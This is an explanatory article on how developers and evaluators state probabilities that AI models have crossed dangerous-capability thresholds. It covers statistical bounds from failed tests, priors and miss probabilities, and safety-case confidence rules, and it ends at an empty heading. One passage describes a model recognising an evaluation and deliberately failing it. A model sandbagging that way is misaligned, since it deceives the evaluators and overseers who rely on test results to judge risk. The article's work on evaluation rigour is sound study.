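# False precision in probability statements about dangerous AI capabilities

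## What a statement about a dangerous capability claims, and the forms it takes

False precision means stating a figure more exactly than the evidence warrants. In AI safety, the charge arises when a developer or outside evaluator puts a probability on the claim that a model can do something dangerous, such as giving a novice real help towards a biological weapon. Developers have to take a position on such claims before they release a model, but their tests often do not settle the matter. Some researchers therefore want developers to state, as a percentage, how likely they think the claim is to be true. Critics object that such a percentage looks like a measurement but is not one.

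### Dangerous capabilities and thresholds

A dangerous capability is a model's ability to do something that would materially help cause severe harm, such as developing weapons, carrying out cyberattacks or automating AI research. In *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, an early account of the idea, Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) argued that developers must be able to find such abilities by testing, and must test separately whether a model is inclined to use them for harm. The dispute over probability statements concerns the abilities rather than the inclination to use them.

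A capability threshold is a level of dangerous capability, set in advance by a developer, at which the developer says a model needs stronger safeguards. It is a conditional promise. In the post introducing the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2026) says that under the original 2023 policy, if a model exceeded a certain level, the company should bring in stricter safeguards against misuse and theft of the model. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* has two such levels. A model at the High level could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, and a model at the Critical level could open unprecedented new ones.

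The promise binds only if people can tell when its condition holds. According to *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025), developers should define and agree on a threshold while they design the tests, rather than debate it after seeing the results, and experts should be able to reach consensus on whether the results show that the model exceeds it. The published wording makes that difficult. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) compare the companies' cyber thresholds. A model can reach OpenAI's High level by "automating end-to-end cyber operations against reasonably hardened targets". Google DeepMind's threshold requires "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks for additional expected harm at severe scale", where uplift means the help people get from the model beyond what they could manage without it. Anterola and colleagues point out that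 the same model can meet one threshold and not yet the other, because OpenAI's wording describes what the model can do, while Google DeepMind's describes the harm expected to follow.

These documents rarely give figures. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) lists one from the policy of Magic, an AI developer: the model cuts an expert attacker's cost of finding new zero-days (software flaws still unknown to those who could fix them) at least tenfold. The same entry also contains the phrase "a substantial chance". OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* acknowledges that interpreting the industry-wide standards it proposes will always take some judgment.

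The vagueness affects any probability someone assigns to the claim. The statement "the model has crossed the threshold" depends on both what the model can do and what the threshold means, and a person can be unsure of either. Two assessors who agree about everything the model did in testing might still put the probability at 20% and 60%, because only one of them counts an ordinary company network as "reasonably hardened".

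### Why the tests leave room for judgment

Developers usually want to show that a model is below the threshold for a dangerous capability, and they can do this formally with a safety case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes a safety case as a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for the setting in which people will use it. The nuclear power and aviation industries have long used such documents. In the simplest version for an AI model, called an inability argument, the developer argues that the model is safe because it lacks the capability to cause the harm. In the paper's example, the developer divides this claim into several red lines and presents evidence that the model crosses none of them. The reviewer starts by assuming that the system is unsafe, and the developer has to persuade the reviewer otherwise.

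*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) uses an inability argument about cyberattacks. The argument's main claim, "Deploying the AI system does not pose unacceptable cyber risk", rests on two others: that the system would not uplift attackers who use conventional methods in any realistic setting, even without safeguards, and that it poses no risk of novel attacks. Both supporting claims are sweeping negatives, which are hard to prove by testing. A single clean success shows that a model has an ability, but a failure shows only that the model did not succeed with those prompts, those tools and that much effort. A tester who was better at capability elicitation (prompting, equipping or training a model so that tests show the most it can do) might have got a different result. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025)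 states that current tests are in general "not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability".

A model that cannot answer textbook questions about virology is not going to guide anyone through a laboratory, so a simple test was enough to rule out that danger in weak models. Stronger models saturate the tests, which means they score so near the top that the score no longer separates a dangerous model from a harmless one. Anthropic reports that its models now pass most of the biology tests it can run quickly and easily. It can therefore no longer argue strongly that the risk from a given model is low, but the passes are not strong evidence that the risk is high either. Anthropic calls this the "zone of ambiguity". It supported a long trial in a real laboratory to resolve the uncertainty, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models had appeared by the time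 such studies were finished.

Automated AI research presents the same difficulty. METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, reviewed Anthropic's reasoning about Opus 4.6, one of its 2026 models. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the model had saturated most of the relevant tests, and Anthropic based its conclusion primarily on an internal survey of 16 staff. Someone therefore had to make a judgment and decide in what form to report it.

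### Three numbers that are easily confused

Documents about dangerous capabilities contain several kinds of percentages and ratios, often on the same page. Three made-up sentences about a single fictional model illustrate the differences.

*The model found the planted error in a laboratory protocol in 18 of 40 attempts, or 45%.* This is a success rate, the share of attempts at a defined task that a model completes under stated test conditions. It is a measurement, and anyone with the same model, task and settings can repeat it. Its statistical uncertainty is easy to compute. With 40 attempts, the usual 95% interval runs from roughly 30% to 60%, and with 4,000 it would be about three percentage points wide. No number of attempts can establish whether finding planted errors has much to do with making a weapon. Anterola and colleagues attach this caution to the best public test they could find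 for their own purpose, a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. The test measures end-to-end skill in a repeatable way but does not directly estimate how often real attacks would succeed.

*Novices who had the model completed the laboratory task twice as often as novices who had only the internet.* This is an uplift ratio, the success rate of people with the model divided by the success rate of people without it. If 12 of 50 novices succeed with the model and 6 of 50 without, the ratio is 24% over 12%, or 2. It too is a measurement, but of people using the model rather than the model alone, and small trials measure it imprecisely. With those numbers, the 95% interval runs from about 0.8, which would mean the model slightly hindered people, to almost 5. The ratio also leaves out the starting rate, so a rise from 1% to 2% and a rise from 40% to 80% both give 2. It also depends on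 what the model is compared with. Amazon's cyber threshold, as listed by Jackson and colleagues, counts only help beyond other publicly available research or tools, whereas Google DeepMind's, as recorded by Anterola and colleagues, compares with a world "without generative AI". A model that helps only slightly more than its rivals could score low on the first comparison and high on the second.

*The assessors think it 30% likely that the model has crossed the developer's biological threshold.* This is a credence, a person's or group's degree of belief in a claim, stated as a probability. On any fixed reading of the threshold, the model has either crossed it or not. The 30% is the assessors' judgment after weighing the success rates, the uplift trial and whatever else they know, rather than the result of an experiment. Barrett and colleagues explain the distinction with a weather forecaster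 who predicts sun all day tomorrow. If past forecasts of sun have been wrong one time in twenty, she might add that she is 95% confident, which describes her forecasting and the reasons behind it rather than the weather itself.

A model's success rate can be much higher or much lower than an assessor's credence that the model has crossed the threshold. If a model answers 95% of a biology quiz correctly, an assessor who thinks the quiz is easy may still hold a credence of only 10%. Now suppose a model completes a full network intrusion in 2 out of 100 attempts. An attacker who can fail without consequences can keep trying, and the chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts at that rate is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. The assessor may therefore be nearly certain that this model has crossed the threshold, even though its success rate is only 2%.

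A credence about capability also differs from the probability of a catastrophe. In the sketch by Buhl and colleagues, the developer defines unacceptable risk as a chance of at least one in ten million per year of causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths. That chance depends on what the model can do, but also on who wants to do harm, how often they try and which safeguards are in place.

### One claim in five forms

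Assessors can report a judgment in several ways. The table shows the same invented claim, that the model has crossed the developer's biological threshold, in five forms.

| Form | Example |
|---|---|
| Verdict | The model has not crossed the threshold. |
| Single probability | The probability that the model has crossed the threshold is 30%. |
| Range | The probability that the model has crossed the threshold is between 15% and 50%. |
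| Likelihood word | It is unlikely that the model has crossed the threshold. |
| Likelihood with a confidence level | It is unlikely that the model has crossed the threshold; confidence in this judgment is low. |

Companies usually give a yes-or-no verdict. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, for example, Anthropic judges that the model has the capabilities for known chemical and biological weapons but not those for novel ones. A verdict suits an if-then promise, because a developer either applies the stronger safeguards or does not. Barrett and colleagues observe that a yes/no claim leaves whoever decides on release unsure how much confidence to put in it, and giving a probability is the most direct way to tell them. A range replaces the single number, but the reader may not know whether its width reflects disagreement among several assessors or one assessor's uncertainty. Likelihood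 words avoid numbers altogether. Anthropic's *Risk Report* of August 2026 uses them in its headings, where one claim is that models are "unlikely" to have strong covert capabilities and others use "somewhat unlikely" and "very unlikely".

The last form, a confidence level, rates the strength of the evidence behind a judgment, separately from how likely the claim is. One team may call a capability unlikely after a year of laboratory trials, and another may do so after an afternoon of prompting. A confidence level would show readers this difference in evidence, which the word "unlikely" does not.

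Some statements fall between a verdict and a probability. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* said the company "cannot rule out" that its model Astra had reached the Critical level. Taken literally, the phrase means only that OpenAI put the probability above zero. The company still tightened its controls on that basis, and by 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* said the company now believed Astra met the threshold.

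### Two complaints under one name

Precision is different from accuracy. A bathroom scale that shows 71.3 kg five mornings in a row is precise because its readings agree closely, but it is inaccurate if its owner weighs 68 kg. Taking more readings would not correct the error. When someone merely states a figure, precision means how finely the figure is specified. By convention, writers include only the digits they can support, so 37.2% suggests that the writer can exclude 37.1% and 37.3%.

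A single claim turns out true or false, so one outcome cannot show whether a credence of 30% was accurate. Given enough claims with known outcomes, one can check whether an assessor is well calibrated, meaning that about 70% of the claims they gave a credence of 70% prove true, and likewise for other credences. Reporting credences to a tenth of a percentage point does not guarantee good calibration, which an assessor can achieve using only round figures.

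The charge of false precision covers two complaints. The milder one is that a figure has more digits than the evidence supports. Suppose five assessors put the probability that a model has crossed a threshold at 5%, 20%, 36%, 50% and 75%. Their average is 37.2%, but the decimal comes from dividing by five, and nobody on the panel knows anything that would distinguish 37.2% from 35%. The writer can fix this by rounding to "about a third".

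The other, more serious complaint is that the evidence doesn't justify any number, and rounding doesn't address this. A critic looking at the five answers may say that the test results don't favour a third over a tenth or two thirds, that the average depends mainly on who sat on the panel, and that "about a third" is no better founded than 37.2%, only less conspicuous. If she is right, the same objection applies to the ends of a range and to a likelihood word that the writers have defined by a band of percentages.

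Critics give three main reasons for distrusting a stated probability of dangerous capability. First, assessors lack a set of comparable past cases with known outcomes that they could use to derive or check the figure. Second, the people who choose the evidence, the experts and the method of combining the experts' answers can influence the figure, and may have an interest in doing so. Third, readers who find a probability of 30% in a technical document, a few lines below a success rate of 45%, will mistake the probability for a measurement too.

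## How test results become a probability

Assessors who assign a 30% credence to a dangerous capability have to reach that number from test results. They first work out how high the model's success rate on the test tasks could be, given the results they observed. From that they form a credence that the model has the capability, and then they combine it with their judgments about everything else the safety argument relies on. The first step is mostly counting and arithmetic, but the later steps depend increasingly on figures that don't come from any test.

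### From failed attempts to a bound on the success rate

Suppose testers set a fictional model to break into a simulated network 60 times, and it fails every time. The observed success rate is zero, but the rate over an unlimited number of attempts may be higher, and testers can calculate how much higher. If that underlying rate is p and the attempts are independent, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. With a rate of 10%, the chance of 60 failures in a row is only about 0.2%. With a rate of 2%, it is about 30%, so 60 straight failures would not be very surprising from a model that breaks in once in every 50 attempts on average.

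By convention, testers set the 95% upper bound at the rate p that would give a 5% chance of a clean record in n tests. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

| Failures in a row | 95% upper bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 299 | just under 1% |
| 2,995 | just under 0.1% |

When all n attempts fail, the upper bound on the success rate is roughly 3 divided by n, so testers need ten times as many attempts to lower the bound tenfold. Bounding the rate below 1% takes 299 attempts, all of them failures. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives the same figure. A few hundred attempts are easy to run when each is one question and one answer, but not when each takes an AI agent a day and someone has to check the outcome.

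The 95% describes the method and is not a credence. If the true rate were above 4.9%, fewer than one in twenty series of 60 attempts would contain no successes. Whether anyone should be 95% sure that this model's rate is below 4.9% also depends on what they had reason to believe before the test.

*When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, a paper by Bukkapatnam and Karuturi for a workshop at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, turns this reasoning into a formal test. The tester sets a safety threshold in advance, such as a 1% success rate, and concludes that the model is below it only if a model at the threshold would rarely score as low. A small test cannot support that conclusion. Even if the model fails all of 20 attempts, the upper bound on its success rate is 14%. A larger test can still fail to clear a harmless model. A model with a true success rate of 0.1%, a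 tenth of the threshold, has about a 26% chance of succeeding at least once in 299 attempts, and a tester who required zero successes could not then clear it.

A test is underpowered if it is too small to have a good chance of supporting a true conclusion. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi apply their method to published evaluation data and report that several widely cited findings of no dangerous capability are underpowered at the thresholds that the accompanying policy claims imply. They also report that sequential testing reduces the average number of attempts needed by up to 40% when the capability is absent. In a sequential test, the tester checks after each attempt whether the results so far are decisive, using a rule fixed beforehand.

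Testing for several capabilities at once pushes the required number of failures back up. If a tester checks ten capabilities, each with a 5% chance of a false all-clear, the chance of at least one false all-clear could be as high as 40% if the tests are independent. The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the permitted error by the number of tests. Each capability is then allowed a 0.5% chance of a false all-clear, which raises the required number of failures in a row from 299 to 528.

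All of these numbers are valid only if the attempts are independent. But testers may run ten different tasks six times each, and a model that has failed a task once will probably fail it again. If the repeats add no information, the 60 attempts count as only ten, and the bound is 26% instead of 4.9%. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, warns that analysts often overlook that repeats are grouped within tasks, and tasks within domains, and so over- or underestimate models' capabilities.

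Readers can't always make the correction from published results. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) audits zero and near-zero results in developers' documents. The Anthropic result counts tasks, with 30 tries allowed at each. The Google Gemini result counts a challenge as solved if the model succeeds at least once in 5 to 30 tries, depending on the challenge. A reader can't use either count as n in the formula. Where a developer reports "0%" without the number of attempts or the rounding rule, the reader can't be sure there were no successes. The audit covered one early document per developer, so it does not establish how common such reporting is.

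When harmful behaviour is very rare, no practical number of attempts is enough to provide strong evidence about its rate. Kaur, who works at a security company's research lab, uses a clean run, one with no harmful output, to compare two hypotheses: that the model produces harmful output at some worrying rate, or at half that rate. If the higher rate is one in 1,000, a clean run through 520 prompts, the size of the public benchmark AdvBench, multiplies the odds of that rate by 0.77. Hardly anyone would change a decision because of that. Even a clean run of 100,000 prompts cannot halve the odds if the higher rate is below about 14 in a million. Kaur doesn't claim that biological or chemical misuse is that rare, only that current evidence does not rule it out.

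### An early attempt to estimate rates too rare to observe

In 2024, Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to address the problem of rare successes. When a model never completed a dangerous task from start to finish, they estimated its success rate from its performance on parts of the task.

With the milestone method, testers divide the task into stages, test the model on each stage as if it had completed the earlier ones, and multiply the success rates. If a model passes each of three stages in 10% of attempts, its estimated success rate on the whole task is 0.1³, or one in 1,000. A hundred attempts at the whole task would probably produce no successes, but a hundred attempts at each stage would produce about ten per stage, enough to estimate each stage's success rate.

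An expert helped the model with stages it could not pass. At each step, the model produced several possible continuations, ranked by the probability it assigned to them, and the expert chose the first one that would make progress. Choosing option i multiplied the estimated success rate by 1/(i(i + 1)), which is 1/2 for the first option, 1/6 for the second and 1/12 for the third.

Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, checked both methods on ten tasks that GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 could sometimes complete. They ran each task 100 times from start to finish to measure a success rate they could compare with the estimates. When they counted a run as successful only if the model passed every milestone in the prescribed order, the milestone estimates were good, and the measured rate fell outside the 97.5% interval for only one task.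 When they counted any run that ended with the right answer, the measured rate fell outside the interval for seven of the ten tasks. The estimates were too low because the models had found other routes to the answer, which the milestone method does not count.

The expert method did worse, with estimates that had little correlation with the measured rates and were always too low. The penalty explains much of this. Even when almost any continuation would work, the expert's first choice halves the estimate, so ten trivial steps in a row reduce it to one in 1,024.

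The models in that study are long out of date, but the study is still a useful warning about modelled success rates. Its intervals, which looked like ordinary statistical uncertainty, covered the scatter from running only 100 attempts but not the possibility that the method's assumptions were wrong. The resulting error made the models look less capable than they were.

An estimate can also depend on a hidden assumption about whether an agent keeps its progress after a failure. In DeepMind's tests, the Gemini 1.0 models failed all ten attempts at each of one task's four milestones. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) uses those forty failures to calculate, at 97.5% confidence, how many attempts an agent could make before its chance of completing the task might exceed 1%, counting each try at a milestone as one attempt. The limit is 169 attempts,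 or 185 with a computer-assisted proof, if every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, but only ten if the agent keeps the milestones it has already passed.

The right figure depends on how a real attack works, which testers cannot learn by studying the forty failures. The calculation also assumes that in deployment the chance of success at a milestone never exceeds the rate in the tests, whatever the circumstances. A shared cause would violate this assumption. Suppose that in 5% of attacks the attacker knows a trick that guarantees success at two milestones, and that in the other 95% the attacker always fails both. Each milestone has a success rate of 5%, and multiplying the two rates gives 0.25%, but the chance of passing both is 5%.

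### From the bound to a credence

A bound on the success rate describes only the test tasks. To form a credence that the model has the dangerous capability, an assessor also needs her prior, q, and the miss probability, m. The prior is her credence before seeing the results, and the miss probability is the chance that the tests fail to show a capability the model has.

It helps to imagine 1,000 models about which the assessor knows equally little. With a prior of 0.2, she expects 200 of them to have the capability. If the miss probability is 0.1, the tests will miss 20 of those 200. The other 800 models lack the capability, and on the simplifying assumption that such models always fail, all 800 fail too. So 820 models fail the tests, and 20 of them are dangerous. That is 2.4%. In general, the credence after failed tests is

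qm / (qm + 1 − q).

Four assessors who read the same failed tests with different values of q and m end up far apart:

| Prior (q) | Miss probability (m) | Credence after the failed tests |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 2.4% |
| 0.2 | 0.3 | 7% |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 9% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 33% |

The highest credence is about fourteen times the lowest, and the difference comes entirely from figures the assessors supplied themselves. A team in this position could publish the range instead of picking one row. If it publishes only "7%", readers cannot tell that a colleague with the same data and a slightly lower opinion of the tests would have given a different figure.

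The arithmetic is simpler in odds. A prior of 0.2 is odds of 1 to 4, and failed tests multiply the odds by the miss probability, m. If m is 0.1, the odds become 1 to 40, which is 2.4% again. The failed tests therefore affect the credence only through m. If m is 1, they provide no information and the credence stays at 0.2.

The number of attempts affects the credence only through the miss probability m, and further attempts soon stop lowering m by much. A capable model may fail because of bad luck or because the tests are faulty, and more attempts help only with bad luck. Suppose the assessor thinks there is a 20% chance that the tests could never show the capability, and that otherwise a capable model would succeed in 5% of attempts. After 60 failures, the miss probability is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.95⁶⁰, or about 0.24. After 600 failures, it is 0.20. With a prior of 0.2, ten times as much testing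 lowers her credence from 5.6% to 4.8%. The upper bound on the success rate falls from 4.9% to about 0.5%, so a reader who saw only the bound would think the evidence had become ten times stronger.

The assumption that harmless models always fail also matters, and saturated tests violate it. Kaur gives made-up rates for a procedure that succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 85% of acceptable ones. Its miss probability is 0.1, the same as in the first row of the table. But a failure is unusual for either kind of model, so it lowers the credence from a prior of 0.2 to only about 14%, where the simple formula gives 2.4%. Kaur concludes that when evaluators report how often an attack succeeds, readers also need to know how often the same attack would succeed against a model that poses no unusual danger.

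### Why the miss probability is uncertain

Testers can't work out the miss probability from the test results alone, because a missed capability and an absent one produce the same failures. They have to judge it from what they know about the tests, which can miss a capability in several ways.

Test results can understate what a model can do if testers elicit its capabilities poorly. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) cite a benchmark on which GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of a class of software flaws. When another team gave the same model better scaffolding, the software that prompts it repeatedly and connects it to tools, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them when allowed several attempts. The example is old, and it shows that a large underestimate has happened but not how often to expect one. Barnett and Thiergart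 argue more broadly that testers have no principled way to tell whether they have got the most out of a model.

Whether testers have missed a capability also depends on who the adversary is. If the worry is misuse by amateurs, testers only need to draw out what amateurs could. Barnett and Thiergart accept that testers can probably outdo amateurs, particularly if testers can retrain the model for the dangerous task or use a version without safety training. That advantage may disappear against a state's hackers, or once someone has stolen the model. The same tests can therefore have a low miss probability for one threat and a high one for another. The forum post *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* argues that developers draw too little out of their models and publish too little for outsiders to judge how much they have missed.

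A model might also recognise that it is being tested for hacking skills and do badly on purpose. Training it on examples of the task may reveal the skill, but as Barnett and Thiergart note, this works only where people have examples to train on, and nobody has examples of attacks that no human has thought of. Deliberate failure also makes the number of tests misleading. If a model decides once to fail whenever it detects an evaluation, twenty failed tests may all result from that one decision. Kaur uses information theory to make the same point, that when all the observations pass through one strategic choice, together they cannot provide more evidence than passes through that choice.

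The test tasks also differ from the real threat. Nobody can ethically check whether an amateur with an AI model can build a biological weapon. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, acknowledges this and gives an example of what testers measure instead, which is whether a model can help someone pass a multiple-choice test on synthesising a pathogen. A model could fail a substitute test like this and still be useful in a laboratory, perhaps because it is poor at recalling facts in exam form but good at working out why an experiment went wrong. How likely this is depends on biology and on how people work.

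Barnett and Thiergart conclude that evaluations cannot establish an upper limit on what a model can do. They are right if they mean a guaranteed limit, because no number of failed tests reduces m, the probability that a capable model fails them, to zero. They also write that a failure to elicit a capability "does not on its own provide strong evidence" that the model lacks it. That is a claim about the size of m. If m is 0.5, failed tests still lower a 50% credence that the model has the capability to 33%, and if m is 0.1, they lower it to 9%. Failed tests are evidence whenever a capable model would have been less likely to fail them than a harmless one. The strength of that evidence is still disputed, and someone has to judge it before calculating a probability.

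### Combining judgments across an argument

A probability estimate for one capability is seldom enough to decide whether to release a model. A safety case has many parts, each with its own uncertainty, and a developer who wants one figure for the whole case has to combine these uncertainties.

Barrett and colleagues tried this on a fragment of the cyber inability argument they studied. Part of that argument concerns kinds of attack that nobody has invented yet. Testers can't test for those, so the argument relies on the developer noticing a new kind of attack and taking the model offline within seven days. Three claims support this: monitoring detects every novel attack within one day, the developer revises its safety case within another five, and it takes the model offline within one more. For illustration, Barrett and colleagues gave these claims probabilities of 0.6, 0.9 and 0.8, given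 the evidence. They also assigned probabilities to four side-claims, which are conditions that must hold for the steps of the argument to be sound. In practice, these probabilities would come from experts or from the panel of language models that Barrett and colleagues propose.

Barrett and colleagues then combined the seven figures by two rules from Assurance 2.0, a method for building and checking safety cases. The product rule multiplies them. The three main claims alone give 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.43, and the side-claims bring the overall confidence down to about 0.2. The sum-of-doubts rule adds up each claim's doubt, which is one minus its probability, and subtracts the total from one. The three main claims have doubts of 0.4, 0.1 and 0.2, which leaves 0.3. The side-claims push the total doubt above one, so the result is negative, and Barrett and colleagues round it to 0, compared with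 about 0.2 under the product rule.

The two rules agree when all the inputs are high. For this fragment, which is only a small part of the full argument, to reach 95% with seven equal inputs, each has to be about 99.3% under either rule. Barrett and colleagues doubt that developers could reach such figures for claims about people and organisations. If every input is 98% instead, the product is 87%, which clearly misses a 95% standard. To judge whether the fragment meets the standard, assessors therefore have to tell a 98% claim, which would be wrong once in 50 cases, from a 99.3% claim, which would be wrong about once in 140.

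The product rule is correct only if the claims are independent, meaning that learning one is true would not change the probability of the others. Barrett and colleagues point out that these claims are not independent. The same staff, budget and research may lie behind the monitoring, the revision and the shutdown, so a company that is good at one is probably good at the others. When claims tend to hold or fail together, the chance that all of them hold is higher than the product. For the three main claims, the true figure could be anywhere from 0.3, if no two ever fail at once, to 0.6, the probability of the weakest claim, if they hold together as often as possible. Multiplication gives 0.43, but anyone who reports that figure is assuming independence, which the safety case may never state.

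The sum-of-doubts rule applies even to correlated claims, because the chance that at least one claim fails can never exceed the sum of the separate chances. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), who developed the method, state this in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, though Barrett and colleagues write that this rule needs independence too. The rule gives a guaranteed minimum for the probability that all the claims hold, but for long arguments that minimum is usually zero.

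Under either rule, a more thorough argument can score lower than a careless one. Suppose a developer's argument has seven components at 97% each, which multiply to 81%. A more careful colleague adds seven assumptions that the first version took for granted, each also 97% likely to hold, and the product falls to 65%. The model is no more dangerous than before, and the first version depended on the same assumptions without stating them. Assurance 2.0 allows assessors to raise the figures by hand to compensate. Barrett and colleagues note that such adjustments are subjective and make assessments harder to compare or reproduce.

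Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommend either rule for general use. They write that both produce very low figures at the top of an argument, and that these figures depend little on what the argument is. An arguer may list several claims because all of them must hold, or because each supports the same conclusion in a different way, and the old rules treat the two cases alike. Bloomfield and Rushby's new method uses different formulas depending on why the claims are listed.

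Suppose two teams use different techniques to test a model for a capability, and neither finds it. Each team's tests have a 0.3 probability of missing the capability if it is present. If their misses are independent, the chance that both miss it is 0.09, and a prior of 0.2 falls to about 2%. If both teams rely on the same scaffolding and the same idea of how an attack would go, the second team's result may add nothing, and the credence stays at the 7% reached after the first. Ignoring dependence here makes the model look safer than it is, whereas it had the opposite effect in the monitoring claims. An assessor who assumes independence throughout a safety case therefore can't tell whether the final figure is likely to be too high or too low.

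### Whether anyone should trust the combined figure

Engineers were arguing about such calculations well before anyone applied them to AI. In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, written for NASA, Graydon and Holloway (2016) reviewed the existing proposals for quantifying confidence in safety arguments, twelve of them according to Rushby (2017). They found little evidence that any of the techniques would give trustworthy results when used by working safety engineers. Proponents had not usually run controlled experiments or tested their techniques on historical cases. Instead, they typically offered an example in which the calculation produced a plausible figure. That is weak support, because the person writing the example can choose the inputs, and a method that does well on one example could still fail badly on other arguments.

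Bloomfield and Rushby reply that the counterexamples in Graydon and Holloway's critique do not affect their new method. If so, the method improves on its predecessors, because its arithmetic does not produce absurd results in the known cases. But the complaint about missing experiments remains unanswered until somebody shows that systems with a calculated confidence of 95% turn out to be safe more often than systems with 80%.

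Bloomfield and Rushby write that confidence figures are subjective judgments, not objective measurements. They say assessors should first check that the argument is logically sound and search for reasons it might be wrong, and only then attach numbers to the doubts that remain. SRI's *CLARISSA Confidence Measures*, a set of slides about the software for the method, states that users track an argument's weak and strong parts with the probabilistic doubt but do not base overall decisions on it. Barrett and colleagues add that Bloomfield and Rushby see the calculation as suited mainly to less critical systems. By that standard, it is poorly suited to a model that may help people make weapons.

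The arithmetic can still be useful in that limited way. In the monitoring example, raising the probability of the weakest claim from 0.6 to 0.9 would raise the product of the three main claims from 0.43 to 0.65, while making the revision procedure perfect would raise it only to 0.48. The developer should therefore work on the monitoring first, and this would hold even if every input were off by several points.

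## The objection that the numbers have no anchor

An assessor who turns a model's failed tests into a credence that it is dangerous has to supply a prior and the probability that the tests missed a real capability. Critics ask what she bases these on. An insurer who puts a driver's yearly chance of an accident at 5% can point to the records of thousands of similar drivers. An assessor who puts the probability that a model has crossed a biological threshold at 30% has no such record of similar models, and no tested theory for converting a score on a virology quiz into the help a real attacker would get. Nobody can check her calibration afterwards, either, if the claims she judges rarely turn out visibly true or false. If the critics are right, the 30% describes the assessor rather than the model, and nobody could show whether she or a colleague who said 3% or 70% had made a mistake.

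### The argument about extinction

The best-known version of this objection is in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, by the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024). It concerns the probability that AI will wipe out humanity, not what a model can do. They argue that a forecaster has only three ways to persuade a sceptic.

A forecaster can estimate a probability inductively by picking a reference class, a set of similar past events, and using the frequency in that set. Choosing the set always involves some intuition, but for car accidents the choice might change the estimate by only 20% or so, which insurers can tolerate. For extinction by AI, people have tried animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these bears on whether anyone will build a superintelligent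 system or lose control of it.

The deductive way to estimate a probability is to calculate it from a model of how the world works. Nobody has recorded a catastrophic asteroid impact, but astronomers can estimate the chance of one because they have seen thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate from the relation between size and frequency. Narayanan and Kapoor see no comparable model for technological progress and governance.

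That leaves subjective probability, where the forecaster gives a judgment without showing how she reached it. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the middle half of the AI experts' estimates of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 ranged from 0.25% to 12%. Among the superforecasters, people with a record of accurate forecasts, three quarters gave 1% or less. Narayanan and Kapoor add that a subjective estimate still has to rest on past cases or a theory, even though the forecaster doesn't have to explain which she used.

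A good track record can't make up for the missing explanation when the events are very rare. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event. One reports it exactly, and the other never goes below 1%, even for a risk of one in a million. Under the logarithmic score, which depends on the probability a forecaster gave to what happened, it would take around a hundred million forecasts before the exact forecaster had a 95% chance of getting the better score. Under the Brier score, which uses the squared gap between forecast and outcome, it would take around a trillion.

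Narayanan and Kapoor limit their conclusion to public policy, because a government that restricts people's freedom owes them an explanation. They accept that forecasts may help companies and other private decision makers. Their objection therefore applies to a regulator that relies on a credence, but not to a developer that uses the same credence to decide whether to release a model.

### Which parts carry over to capability claims

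The argument about rare events mostly doesn't apply to capability claims. Suppose a developer gives each of many capability claims a credence of 30%, but only 10% of such claims are true. Detecting the error would take about 40 claims with known outcomes, far fewer than a hundred million, with a 5% risk of missing it and a 5% risk of wrongly faulting a developer whose 30% was right. Distinguishing 30% from 25% with the same error rates would take about 860 claims, so a realistic track record could justify "about a third" over "a tenth" but could hardly justify the second digit. Both counts assume independent claims, and claims about successive versions of one model are not independent. The argument about rare events also still applies to a developer who wants to state a credence of 0.1%.

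AI models come in long series, so the scores of earlier models are a usable reference class for the score of the next one. There is no such reference class for estimating harm from a score, because nobody has a list of models with known scores and known usefulness to people who were actually building weapons.

The deductive part of the objection applies here almost unchanged. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) treat capability scores as inputs to a risk estimate, not as risk estimates themselves, in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*. They write that researchers still have to develop validated mappings from laboratory evaluations to real-world risk. Better measurement of capabilities does not supply those mappings. METR (2025) introduced a pilot survey on automated AI research by reporting some progress in measuring the relevant abilities but significant disagreement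 about what the measurements imply.

Experts disagree about AI progress as well as about extinction. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, split the variation in experts' forecasts into each expert's own uncertainty and the disagreement between experts, and found that each accounted for roughly half. A developer who consults one expert therefore sees only about half of the variation, even if that expert gives a range that honestly reflects her doubts.

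### Claims that do resolve

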